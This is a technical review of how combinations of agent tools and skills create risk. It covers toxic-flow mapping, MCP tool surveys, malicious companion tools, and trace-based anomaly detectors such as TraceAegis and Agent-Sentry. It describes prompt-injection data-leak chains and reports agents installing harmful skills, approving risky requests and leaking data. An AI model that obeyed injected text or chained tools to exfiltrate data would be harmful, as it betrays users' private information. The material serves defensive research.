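| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% |

The contrast between 1.4% and 33.6% is weaker evidence than it looks. A run counted as harmful only if the first skill found a target and the second skill changed that same target. A run with only one of the skills could hardly meet this condition whatever the agent did, so the scoring partly explains why the single-skill rates were near zero.

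Rates ranged from 0.0% to 91.5% across the nine models, although all had the same pairs of skills and would have had the same closure. For the two Claude models, having both skills did not raise the rate. An operator therefore cannot estimate the risk of a set of tools without knowing which model will use them. Spelling out the chain raised the average rate only slightly, to 35.9%, and the more susceptible models mostly connected the skills without being told to.

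The second part tests whether a favourable review makes an agent install a harmful skill. Across five models, with 401 trials each, the average installation rate was 1.1% without the review and 83.9% with it. With the review, Claude Opus 4.6 installed the skill in 25.2% of trials, while the other four models each did so in more than 96%. But the skill is itself harmful, so a competent check of it alone could have prevented the damage. These cases are evidence of misplaced trust more than of safe tools failing together.

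The third part asks agents to decide on risky requests, and its evidence for a composition effect is mixed. The average approval rate rose from 15.7% with unrelated context to 27.0% with an ordinary task description, but this increase is not an effect of combining skills, because no other skill had given advice. With strong advice from an earlier skill, the rate was 34.0%. In 52 cases that met a stricter audit standard, the researchers also tested weaker advice, limited to plain findings. In those cases, the approval rate was 18.4% with the weaker advice and 35.1% with the task description alone. Extra context can also lower the approval rate, as it did for GPT-5.4, which approved 9.5% of risky requests with unrelated context and 7.1% with the task description.

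All three parts use simulated files, services and approvals, so the researchers can check exactly what changed. The rates describe behaviour in cases built to contain a dangerous path, so operators cannot use them to estimate how often such paths occur in ordinary work.

Xie and colleagues also estimate how small risks accumulate. If N possible paths have an average risk of r, they approximate the chance that at least one ends in harm as 1 − (1 − r)^N. With 1,000 paths and a risk of 0.1% per path, that chance is about 63%. They present the formula as an approximation for accounting purposes and do not claim that real failures are independent. The estimated risk rises with the number of possible paths, which can grow roughly as n^k for n skills and chains of length k.

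### Combinations that no rule describes

Software can enforce a rule against a combination of tools once somebody has written it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a policy that lets an agent use a database tool and a GitHub tool separately but blocks their use in sequence, because database records would flow into an external update. The defence in *Unsafe Only in Combination* assigns weights to unsafe combinations of capabilities and alters tool calls that would complete one. It reduced the attack success rate in the main tests from 27.03% to 1.18%. Those tests use established attack benchmarks, so the result concerns kinds of combination that researchers already know.

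Closure can reveal some surprises, because rules written by different people can link up. The flaws in Anthropic's Git server provide an example, simplified here into three rules:

1. {write files, use the Git server} → {run programs}
2. {run programs, connect to the network} → {send outside}
3. {read private data, send outside} → {leak}

An agent might be able to write files, use the unpatched Git server, connect to the network and read private data. None of its tools is listed as having the capability "send outside", but the closure includes the leak after three rounds. These four capabilities form a minimal unsafe set. An analyst who knew only the third rule might never think of Git as a way to send data.

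Without the first rule, the calculation stops immediately and the same agent appears safe. Few deployers would have known to write that rule before Cyata's researchers worked out how the Git server treated its settings. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that unconstrained combinations of tools can cause problems that are hard to foresee. A clean result from a closure calculation therefore means only that the known rules do not lead to a forbidden outcome.

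Traces are one place to look for the missing rules. Spera analysed 900 public traces of agents and planners using several tools, and found that 42.6% had a joint dependency, where a step needed two or more earlier capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% in one collection, where a program inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% in the other, which already had dependency labels. Two people labelled a 10% sample of the first collection by hand and largely agreed with each other. Checks on two further collections were still pending.

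These dependencies come from ordinary tasks, such as a booking that needs both a date and a customer number, so the figure does not measure how often harm occurs. It does suggest that analysts who record only links from one tool to another would misdescribe a large share of normal work. Traces also supply only part of what a safety rule needs. A program may learn from them that two capabilities together make a third possible, but someone still has to decide whether to forbid the third.

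## Mapping risky tool chains before the agent runs

To calculate a closure, an analyst needs rules, written by someone who knows the particular tools, about what those tools make possible together. Toxic flow analysis needs less preparation. A toxic flow is a possible sequence of tool calls that would violate security if the agent executed it. To find one, the analyst gives each tool a few general labels, such as "reads private data", and searches for combinations of labels that would be dangerous in almost any agent. The analyst can do this before the agent runs. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security firm Snyk, introduced the method in July 2025 and included an early version in its scanner, MCP-scan.

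Invariant Labs argues that a security review has to consider every possible subset of an agent's tools, because the agent may use any of them together. Fifty tools have 2^50 subsets, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Labeling the tools makes the search manageable, because only a few combinations of labels matter and tools without a relevant label can be ignored.

### From a list of tools to a list of flows

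The analyst first inventories the agent's tools by finding the connected servers in its configuration and requesting each server's tool names, descriptions and input schemas. Snyk's *Agent Scan* automates this for the agents, MCP servers and skills on a user's machine. The inventory should also include tools built into the agent, such as a shell, which no server lists.

The analyst then labels each tool. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, the guide to MCP-scan's warnings, uses four labels:

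| Label | What the tool can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Return text that an outsider may have written | Fetch a web page |
| Private data | Give the agent private information | Read a file on the user's machine |
| Public sink | Send information to an outsider or publish it | Write to a public repository |
| Destructive | Cause damage that nobody can reverse | Delete a file or send money |

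One tool can have several labels. A tool that reads email, for instance, returns private messages, some of which strangers wrote.

The analyst next draws a graph in which each tool is a point and an arrow from one tool to another means that the agent could call the second after the first. If the agent can call any tool after any other, a graph of 50 tools has 2,450 arrows and rules out no chains. To make the graph informative, the analyst can keep only the arrows where one tool's output could serve as the next tool's input, or delete those that a policy blocks.

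Finally, the analyst searches the graph for two patterns. A data leak flow combines untrusted content, private data and a public sink, and these three labels correspond to the lethal trifecta. A destructive flow combines untrusted content and a destructive tool. In both, hostile text reaches the agent during an unrelated task and redirects it to the other tools in the flow. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) says that the method scores each flow it finds, but the paper gives no formula. A sensible score would rise with the sensitivity of the data, the number of outsiders the sink can reach, and the likelihood that an agent would use the tools together.

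Snyk Labs describes a data leak flow in Cursor, a coding application. The agent read tickets from the issue tracker Jira, which supplied the untrusted content. It could also read local files that might contain passwords and make web requests. Other tools could fill the same roles. For example, a tool that reads public pull requests could replace the Jira tool, and a database could replace the local files.

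### Fifty tools and one wrong label

Suppose an office agent has 50 tools, which form 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets of three. An analyst labels 5 tools as taking in untrusted content, 8 as reading private data and 4 as public sinks, with no tool having more than one label. A data leak flow needs one tool of each kind, so the analyst has 5 × 8 × 4 = 160 sets to review, less than 1% of the total.

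An agent could call the tools in each triple in six orders, but the attack works only in the two where the sink comes last. In the order Invariant Labs describes, hostile text arrives first and makes the agent look for private data. The agent may instead have already read the private data for the user's own task, in which case the hostile text only has to make the agent send it.

All 160 triples come from 17 labelled tools, so much of the reviewer's work is checking their labels. The operator can also use the list to decide what to change, since disabling one sink removes 40 triples. An analyst worried about accidental leaks can ignore the untrusted-content label and review 8 × 4 = 32 pairs instead. Those pairs would include the one behind the leaked API key, because that agent could both read files and push to GitHub.

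One wrong label changes the list considerably:

| Labelling error | Triples listed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 8 × 4 = 160 | |
| One sink left out | 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 | 40 real triples missing |
| One untrusted-content tool left out | 4 × 8 × 4 = 128 | 32 real triples missing |
| One private-data tool left out | 5 × 7 × 4 = 140 | 20 real triples missing |
| One harmless tool labelled as a sink | 5 × 8 × 5 = 200 | 40 false triples added |

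The size of each error is the product of the counts of the other two kinds of tool, so a mistake about the scarcest kind, here the sinks, causes the largest error.

A tool that should have two labels but gets only one causes a less obvious problem. Suppose one of the five untrusted-content tools fetches web pages. In the Cursor case, Snyk Labs counted web requests as a sink because the requested address can carry data to an outsider. A page fetcher with both labels needs only a private-data tool to complete a leak. The corrected list has 8 pairs that include the fetcher and 4 × 8 × 4 = 128 triples that do not, for a total of 136 minimal unsafe sets. An operator who relied on the original list might disable the four known sinks and conclude that no data leak flow remained, but all eight pairs would still work.

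### A survey of 12,230 tools

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) labelled tools on a much larger scale. Their September 2025 survey covered 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. They collected the servers from two public directories and an open-source list, keeping only those they could start with a standard packaged command. They looked for the same three roles, which they call external ingestion, privacy access and network access.

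The researchers classified the tools in two stages. First, a language model read the descriptions and input schemas of all the tools on a server together, assigned capabilities to each tool and explained its reasoning. Three people checked the results and settled disagreements by majority vote. In the second stage, an agent in a real application tried to use each candidate tool, where possible with test data the researchers had planted. A language model and the same three reviewers then examined the logs to see whether each tool had done what its assigned capabilities implied. The human checks took 71 hours in the first stage and 143 in the second.

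Zhao and colleagues also measured how well the language model's first-stage labels agreed with the reviewers':

| Capability | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Privacy access | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Network access | 81.1% | 99.6% |

These are good results for single labels, but a list of triples built from the model's labels is likely to have a larger share of false entries than the labels themselves, because a triple is correct only if all three of its labels are. If the same rates applied to the fifty-tool agent and the errors were independent, the list would contain about 253 triples. About 151 of them, or 60%, would be real, and about 9 of the 160 real triples would be missing.

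Live testing reduced the numbers far more, confirming only 1,062 of the 5,666 tools that the first stage had identified as potentially risky. The confirmed tools made up 8.7% of all the tools in the survey. Some of the other 4,604 presumably could not do what their descriptions implied, but the researchers could not properly test others. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens for outside services where the researchers could not easily register, and others needed complicated set-ups or did not run reliably. The 1,062 is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the number of risky tools.

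Those tools came from 370 servers, 27.2% of the total. Zhao and colleagues report 121 servers with external ingestion tools, 149 with privacy access tools, 89 with network access tools and 2 with all three. They describe the first three counts as servers with "at least one" tool of the given kind, but the numbers fit servers that have only that kind. When servers with more than one kind are included, the totals are 128, 155 and 96.

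Only 2 of 1,360 servers could complete a data leak flow alone, so inspecting servers one at a time would reveal little risk. But users connect several servers, and ten picked at random from the survey would have about a one in five chance of providing all three capabilities the flow needs. Real users choose servers for a purpose, so their chance could be higher or lower, but the calculation shows how quickly rare capabilities accumulate in one agent.

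### Tools that misdescribe themselves

Labels based on tool descriptions are only as reliable as the descriptions. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a study for the NDSS security conference, examined what a dishonest tool could do to the others in an agent's set. The tool presents itself as a useful companion to another tool, for example by offering to check that tool's input, and the agent calls it just before or after the other tool. It can then collect the data the other tool handles ("harvesting") or alter that tool's inputs or results ("polluting"). These cases are not harmful combinations of safe tools, because the malicious tool is not acceptable on its own. They matter for mapping because they show that adding one tool can change how an agent uses the rest.

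The researchers built an analyser called Chord, which tests one existing tool at a time. It generates a malicious tool to accompany the target and gives an agent tasks that require the target. It then checks in three stages whether the agent calls the malicious tool, whether that tool obtains the target's data and whether it can corrupt the target's inputs or results. Each stage has five rounds with the malicious tool positioned before the target and five with it positioned after. The researchers collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and managed to run 66 of them. Agents called the malicious tool alongside 50 of the 66. The malicious tools obtained data from 48 and corrupted the inputs or results of 45.

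A tool counted as vulnerable if the companion succeeded in at least one of the five rounds, so these figures overstate how often a single attempt would work. The sample also left out tools that required paid accounts or elaborate set-ups. The weakness lies in how the model uses descriptions to decide which tool to call next, so the developers of the 50 tools may not have made any mistake, and no label on the existing tool would have warned an analyst about the weakness.

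Scanners can catch some of this. MCP-scan warns when a tool's description mentions a tool on another server, or when a description has changed since an earlier scan. The second warning is useful because a malicious tool can have a harmless description during review and load a different one later, as Li and colleagues point out. They also tried four existing defences on a sample of ten tools and found none clearly effective. A prompt-injection detector rated most of the companions' output as safe because the output contained data and no instructions.

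### How often a possible chain becomes a real one

A chain that looks complete on a map may be impossible to run because its tools are incompatible. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) address this in *ChainFuzzer* by reading the tools' code as well as their descriptions. They studied 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools in total, an average of 49.9 each, which is about as many as the agent in the example has.

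The method works backwards from the sinks. It counts a tool as a sink only if the tool's input can influence a risky operation in its code, such as running a command or querying a database. It then looks for tools that could feed the sink, either directly, as when a tool returns a web address and the sink accepts one, or indirectly, as when a tool writes a file that the sink reads. These rules produce too many chains, so a language model discards those that no realistic task would involve. For example, a tool that summarises documents and a tool that creates a database index both handle text, but an agent would have little reason to use one after the other.

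The method found 199 sinks and 2,388 chains, or about 119 chains per agent. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the chains by hand and found that every link was real in 183 of them, or 91.5%. That is far better than the 60% calculated above for labels alone, but the comparison is loose because the two figures measure different things. The check covered only chains that the method had found, so it doesn't measure how many the method missed.

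Each agent then tried to carry out the 200 chains. With initial prompts that spelled out the steps, the agents completed the whole chain in only 27.05% of runs. Runs failed because the agent chose other tools, passed the wrong values or lacked a file that a later step needed. After an automatic procedure repaired the prompts, the rate rose to 95.45%. This higher rate is more relevant to deliberate attacks than to accidents, because an attacker can also keep revising an instruction until it works.

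Across all the chains, further testing confirmed 365 security faults in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. The tests included deliberate attempts to get past the model's refusals, so the results reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve. They still strongly support mapping, because tests of single tools would have missed more than four-fifths of the faults.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten data leak flows built from popular tools in their survey. They ran each flow ten times in Cursor, with hostile text planted and no human approving the calls. Nine of the ten flows leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs did. The most vulnerable flow, which combined a page fetcher, a file reader and an email sender, leaked data in eight runs. The flow that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a project-planning tool and a tool for music collections.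 The researchers concluded that a flow is more likely to succeed when its tools have related functions. Ten flows are too few to establish this, but the results support giving chains of unrelated tools a lower score.

The choice of model mattered even more. A further test of one flow used three styles of hostile text and up to five applications, with the same tools and map throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 runs, and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60.

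### The control in the skills study

The study of skills by Wang and colleagues maps a very large number of skill pairs and tests what models do. Its scanner flagged 47,075 pairs of individually safe skills, some of which matched several forbidden patterns, for a total of 78,878 matches. In the audit, 18.2% of matches were valid, which gives roughly 14,400 real risks. If the matches for a given pair tend to be all valid or all invalid, about 4% of all the pairs are risky. The estimate is uncertain because the 95% interval for the share of valid matches is 11.3% to 27.4%, and because it relies on one human auditor who saw two language models' verdicts first.

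For their control, in which only the installed skills varied, the researchers gave six models the same direct request to download and run a program, with three runs per condition:

| Skills installed | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

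The count in the last row, for the risky pair, is about level with the counts for an unrelated pair and for a single skill. It should have been the highest if the risky pair had caused the compliance, so the request and the model's willingness explain compliance better than the pair does. The study does not establish why compliance fell when any skill was present, but it fell about as much with the unrelated pair, so the risk in the pair does not explain the fall.

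The control also has limits. Its six models all came from companies other than Anthropic, so they did not include Claude Haiku 4.5, and they answered in text without any tools to call. In its own trials, Haiku had a shell, which can download, save and run a program by itself. Haiku therefore had every capability in the forbidden pattern before anyone added a skill. Anyone relying on a map of skills that leaves out the agent's own tools will blame the skills for something the agent could already do.

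The researchers also asked for the harmful act outright, so the models had nothing to connect. Xie and colleagues gave neutral instructions, which left the agent to connect the skills itself. The two studies are therefore compatible. A model that will do something dangerous on request does not need a particular pair of skills to prompt it, but a model may still connect two skills unasked during an ordinary task. A map lists these possible connections, but an operator has to test the model to learn how often it makes them.

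### The case for mapping and the case against

Mapping needs no incident or record of past sessions, so an operator can do it on the day an agent goes into service. It also covers chains that no agent has yet executed, if the labels describe them. This is an advantage over methods that learn from traces, because a new agent has no traces and an attacker may choose a chain that has never occurred. Once the labels exist, mapping also takes little compute. The checker that Wang and colleagues propose compares the agent's capabilities before and after each installation in less than a millisecond. In April 2026, Thoughtworks strongly encouraged teams that work with agents to use toxic flow analysis, though it still rated the technique "Assess".

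The main objection is that mapping produces too many warnings. In the skills study, 72% of the flagged pairs matched the pattern in which one skill reads files and another uses the network. The auditor sampled 20 of these matches and judged only 2 to be real risks. Many errors came from the labels, which the scanner assigned by searching for telltale words and code. A phrase such as "no API keys needed" could cause it to label a skill as handling credentials. Better labels would not remove all the unnecessary warnings, because some agents, such as the email assistant described earlier, need all three capabilities to do their job. The assistant's data leak flow is real and permanent, and the operator can act on a warning about it only by removing a function that users want.

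An operator can reduce the number of warnings by reporting only new patterns, as the fast mode of Wang and colleagues' checker does. But once an agent has one file reader and one network tool, adding another tool of either kind triggers no warning. In the fifty-tool example, a fifth sink would add 40 triples, and the operator would not be warned about any of them.

Labels also leave out context. A tool gets the label "reads private data" whether the folder it reads holds lunch menus or passwords, and a messaging tool is labelled "public sink" whether the recipient is a colleague or a stranger. The leaked-key session and its harmless counterpart use the same tools, so they have the same map. Some researchers are trying to add context by analysing the agent's code. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents a framework for tracing what each sensitive operation depends on and recording the security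 conditions around it, along with a collection of 67 real agent repositories for testing such tools. Code analysis can show that a check protects a sink, but it can't show what will be in a file the user opens later.

Harmful changes of state are even harder to map in advance. The agent that lost the only copy of a patent application had read nothing untrusted and sent nothing outside, so neither of Invariant Labs' patterns describes what happened. An analyst could flag every agent that can delete files, but that would cover most coding agents and would not distinguish a deletion that leaves a backup from one that does not. The method of Wu and colleagues helps with data flows because it follows content through files and databases. It records that one tool can read what another wrote, but not how many copies remain at a given moment. A list of tool sets also leaves out repetition. *When Agents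 Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents that can repeat a costly or state-changing action without an effective limit. Such an agent may need only one tool to do damage.

Invariant Labs designed toxic flow analysis to use runtime data as well as configuration. From records of real sessions, an operator could learn which of the 160 triples an agent uses every day and which it has never used. The unused triples still matter because an attacker could introduce one. The first appearance of such a triple in a trace would be a good reason to look at the session, but the operator has to know the agent's normal workflows to recognize it.

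## Mining traces for normal workflows and departures from them

An operator can learn an agent's normal workflows from the logs of its past sessions. The methods come largely from process mining, a field that reconstructs how organisations work from their software records. An analyst turns each trace into a sequence of events, counts which event follows which, uses the counts to build a model of the workflow, and checks new traces against the model. This last step, called conformance checking, finds anomalies, which are departures from the model, but someone still has to work out whether they did any harm.

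### From logs to a workflow model

Agent logs mix fixed fields with free text. Wang and colleagues write in their survey of log analysis that the logging software determines fields such as the type of each step and which step started it, while questions, messages and retrieved documents vary with the task. Before counting anything, the analyst has to replace each record with a short label, called an activity.

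The choice of label determines what the model can detect. Tool names are the obvious choice, but they give every shell command the same label, whether it lists a folder or pushes a repository to GitHub. A label that includes all the arguments is too specific, because hardly any label would occur twice. Wang and colleagues add that records in the same format do not necessarily mean the same thing, so an analyst who merges logs from two agents has to check that "send" means the same kind of action in both.

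The simplest workflow model is a directly-follows graph. Each activity is a point, and an arrow from one activity to another means the second came straight after the first in at least one trace. These arrows show what the agent has actually done, unlike those in a map of toxic flows. The analyst checks a new trace by replaying it along the arrows. Replay fitness is the share of the trace's steps that follow an arrow in the graph, so a fitness of 1 means every step has a precedent.

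### An automaton built from agent traces

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built such models for twelve public collections of traces. They begin with a prefix tree, in which two traces share a path until they differ. The tree accepts only sequences it already contains. They then merge all points reached by the same activity. For example, the trace "search, edit, search" has two "search" points in the tree, and merging them produces a loop between searching and editing. Finally, they delete any arrow between points that occurs only once in the collection, unless it is the only arrow leaving its point.

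The result is a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to the next with each activity. It has a start state and one state for each activity, so the automaton for an agent with 24 activities has 25 states, however long the traces are.

The collections cover areas such as coding, web browsing, desktop control and customer service, and range from 184 to 8,337 traces. For each collection, the researchers built an automaton from 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. The automata had between 7 and 43 states, took at most 110 milliseconds to build, and had a replay fitness of at least 0.997 on the test traces. In the eight main collections, they also rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real traces with the steps shuffled. They were less reliable at detecting a single missing step, such as a safety check that an agent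 skips. Depending on the collection, they rejected between 61% and 98% of traces from which the researchers had removed one step.

An operator also needs to know how many sessions to collect. If there are r legitimate arrows, and each appears in at least a share p of sessions, then

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

sessions are enough to see all of them with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For SWE-agent, a coding agent whose automaton has 51 arrows, Cho and colleagues take p as about 1% and δ as 5%, which gives 693 sessions. If the rarest legitimate step occurs in only one session in a thousand, the requirement rises to about 6,930. Until the operator has collected that many, rare but legitimate work will keep raising alarms. The formula assumes that sessions are independent and that the agent's work does not change.

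The workflow depended little on which model ran the agent. In three customer-service collections, four models worked on the same tasks, and automata built from one model's traces replayed the others' with an average fitness of 0.962 to 0.990. An operator who switches models can therefore probably keep the same automaton, at least at first. The risk may still change, as it did between models in SCR-Bench.

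Cho and colleagues tested the automata mainly on task failure, not security. Nine of the collections have usable outcome labels, and in eight of these the label records whether the agent completed its task. Replay fitness alone predicted failure no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50), because failing runs are made of the same steps as successful ones. They then trained a classifier on more detailed features, such as how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages were, how often it met errors, and how improbable each step was given the one before. The classifier's AUROC reached 0.941 for a telecoms support agent and 0.799 for SWE-agent.

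The ninth collection, ATBench, contains 1,000 traces labelled safe or unsafe, and the classifier scored 0.894 on it. This is the closest the study comes to a security test. But the classifier was trained on both safe and unsafe traces, and its features covered much more than the order of the calls, so the result is not evidence that an analyst with only normal traces could find the unsafe ones.

Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that flags failing SWE-agent runs about a third of the way through. Its F1 score was 0.904, but they point out that flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed.

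### A leak made of familiar steps

A small example shows what a one-step model misses. Suppose an office agent has two normal workflows, and each appears in 100 logged sessions:

- read_private, summarise, save
- read_web, summarise, send_email

In the first, the agent summarises a confidential file and saves the summary beside it. In the second, it summarises a web page and emails the summary to an outside mailing list. One day the agent runs read_private, summarise, send_email, and the confidential summary goes to the list. The analyst replays the trace:

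| Step in the new trace | Earlier sessions with this step |
|---|---|
| start → read_private | 100 |
| read_private → summarise | 100 |
| summarise → send_email | 100 |

Every step of the leak has a precedent, so its replay fitness is 1 and the automaton accepts it. Both workflows pass through the same "summarise" state, which does not record what the agent read before it. The automaton accepts all four routes made from the two ways in and two ways out, although the agent had used only two of them. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial trace can replay successfully if it keeps to the usual pairs of activities. Merging the workflows at a shared state causes this weakness, but it also lets the automaton accept new harmless traces.

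One remedy is to count longer patterns. A model of triples flags read_private, summarise, send_email because that triple has never occurred. But if both workflows sometimes translate the summary, the agent could run read_private, summarise, translate, send_email, and every triple in that trace would have occurred before. The pattern has to be long enough to cover the source, the sink and everything between them.

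Longer patterns need far more data. With 24 activities, there are 576 possible pairs, 13,824 triples and 331,776 sequences of four, so many legitimate long sequences will be missing from the logs. Cho and colleagues compared their method with RPNI, an older algorithm that keeps many more states and so retains more of each trace. Averaged over five collections, RPNI predicted the agent's next step less well than activity frequencies alone. The AUROC of their own failure predictor also fell slightly, by 0.021 on average, when they calculated a step's improbability from the two previous activities instead of one.

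Another remedy is to count how often two activities occur in the same session, however far apart. In the example, read_private appears in 100 of the 200 sessions and send_email in the other 100. If the two were unrelated, about 50 sessions would contain both, but none does. Statistical methods can turn this gap into a score. This approach can detect the leak even when a translation comes between the two calls, but it doesn't check whether any private data reached the email.

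Tracking the provenance of the text resolves that question. The text in every earlier email came from a web page by way of a summary, but the leaked text came from a confidential file. If the model records the text's origin along with each call, the leak differs from every earlier email, however many steps separate the reading from the sending.

The methods give different verdicts on three new sessions, if translation is a normal step in both workflows:

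| New session | Pairs | Triples | Co-occurrence | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_private, summarise, send_email | Accepts | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| read_private, summarise, translate, send_email | Accepts | Accepts | Flags | Flags |
| read_private, summarise, save, read_web, summarise, send_email | Flags | Flags | Flags | Accepts |

The third session is harmless. The agent finishes one normal task and starts the other, and the email contains only the summary of the web page. Three of the methods raise a false alarm because no earlier session combined the two tasks. Provenance classifies all three cases correctly, but it is the hardest to record because a summary may share no exact phrase with its source. It would also fail on the leaked-key session, because the harmless counterpart of that session publishes text from the same file.

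### Levels, units and conditions

TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues' detector, uses longer patterns but first cuts each trace into short units, so it has fewer patterns to learn. One of its two test agents directs patients to hospital departments, of which there are 18. The agent calls a tool that lists valid symptom keywords, then a tool that recommends departments, then a checklist tool for each recommended department.

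The first step infers each tool's level. An algorithm starts with the tool's earliest position in any normal trace and lowers the levels until they are consistent across all traces. Tools that appear in either order relative to each other end up on the same level. Here the keyword tool is on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and the checklist tools on level 3.

Next, TraceAegis splits each trace into units that each contain one tool from each level. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch the two checklists in either order. Both orders produce the same two units, (keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics) and (keywords, recommendation, psychiatry). As a result, 18 units cover the 18 departments, whereas patients who visit two departments could produce 306 ordered traces.

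A language model then writes conditions for each unit. It uses the arguments and results to identify the main action and one set of conditions for each call. For example, knee pain might have led to orthopaedics in one trace and arm pain in another. In a second step, the model merges these into one rule, under which either symptom can lead to orthopaedics. The prompt for this step includes instructions to keep conditions found in most instances and drop the outliers.

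TraceAegis first checks the structure of a new trace. If any unit has never occurred in the normal traces, TraceAegis labels the trace an anomaly. The email leak above would fail this check because its three calls form a new unit. If the structure passes, a language model compares the conditions with the learned rule. This semantic check catches an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even though the sequence of tools is familiar.

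The semantic check matches two sets of conditions if at least one item in each is similar in meaning, and the model is prompted to tolerate extra items. This leniency suits patients who describe their symptoms differently, but it might also let through an email sent to both a familiar recipient and a stranger.

When recovering levels, TraceAegis also assumes that tools on the same level are independent, so that swapping them does not change the outcome. This does not hold for every agent. In the patent example, the order of clearing out old archives and compressing a document affects the outcome. Yet if an agent sometimes does one first and sometimes the other, TraceAegis would put both tools on one level and stop checking their order. Coding agents pose a broader problem because they move back and forth between searching and editing. The published algorithm would put these tools on a single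 level and reduce each unit to one call, leaving almost no structure to check.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the hospital agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each, they collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces contain unfamiliar sequences, which the researchers produced with improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half have familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as a request for an audit service that goes to the equipment division. The best results for each agent were:

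| | Hospital agent, with DeepSeek-V3 | Purchasing agent, with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, language model alone | 0.850 | 0.648 |
| F1, with TraceAegis | 0.965 | 0.936 |
| Unfamiliar sequences caught | 141 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Familiar sequences with wrong content caught | 148 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test in which TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 normal traces for the hospital agent (3.3%) and 18 of 300 for the purchasing agent (6%). With these false positive rates, precision would be much lower where harmful sessions are rare. Results also depended on the language model that wrote and checked the conditions. With Gemma-3-27B, the smallest of the five models tested, F1 fell to 0.814 for the hospital agent and 0.739 for the purchasing agent.

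The researchers then removed one component at a time and reported results for the hospital agent. Without the conditions, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.908 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.892 with GPT-OSS-120B. Without the levels and units, it fell to 0.756 and 0.499 respectively, and the second score is well below the 0.865 that GPT-OSS-120B achieved with no learned rules. When traces were left whole, the language model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one confused rule.

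In a further test, a technology company's internal team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 path anomalies, or 94.3%. In one anomaly, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the check that the report was supposed to include. Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for this test, so it is unclear how often TraceAegis would interrupt the company's normal work.

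All of this evidence comes from favourable conditions. Both benchmark agents follow fixed workflows by design, and the company's agent follows a fixed pattern with limited choices. The researchers also constructed the anomalies, in two categories that correspond to the detector's two checks. Many of these anomalies are ordinary tool faults rather than harmful combinations. The results are good evidence that mining works for an agent with a narrow, repetitive job, but weak evidence that it works for a general assistant.

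### Recording where each argument came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) defends against prompt injection by checking where argument values came from as well as the order of calls. For every argument, the agent must report which earlier call or user request supplied the value, and whether it copied, derived or generated that value. Agent-Sentry adds fields for this information to the tool schemas and removes them before the tool runs. It also separates tools that return untrusted content from those that retrieve trusted data, and checks only calls that take an action, such as sending or deleting.

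An attacker can phrase an injection in many ways, but the action it causes normally uses at least one value from content the attacker controls. In tests with three styles of hostile text, the share of attacks blocked ranged only from 90.8% to 92.3%.

The check has up to three layers. The first is a classifier that uses the preceding calls and the sources of the arguments to label an action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. Sequeira and Iqbal tried two versions, one using XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and one using rules made from eleven simple tests. The second layer compares ambiguous actions with a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier normal sessions. If an action is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request. The classifier learns from labelled attacks as well as normal traces.

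In one test case, a colleague's address is a proper recipient in some sessions and the attacker's target in others, so a list of permitted addresses either lets the attack through or blocks legitimate email. In the attack, the address came from a tool result, and the user had asked only to delete a calendar event. The language model can use this provenance and the user's request to block the email even though the address is on the list.

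Existing benchmarks had too few normal tasks for this kind of learning, so the researchers made their own. A language model proposed tasks for seven agents, in areas such as banking, travel and shopping, and the researchers ran each task to confirm that it worked. With 757 tasks and 3,734 rewordings, they obtained 3,299 normal traces and 2,081 traces of successful attacks. They also collected 670 traces from the original tasks of two established benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. All the tests replay recorded traces:

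| Learned from | Tested on | First layer | Attacks blocked | Normal sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Held-out new tasks | XGBoost | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| New tasks | Held-out new tasks | Rules | 95.3% | 10.7% |
| New tasks | Original tasks | XGBoost | 90.9% | 35.6% |
| New tasks | Original tasks | Rules | 95.0% | 20.9% |
| Original tasks | Held-out original tasks | Rules | 93.2% | 12.9% |
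| Original tasks | The same traces | Rules | 94.3% | 4.9% |

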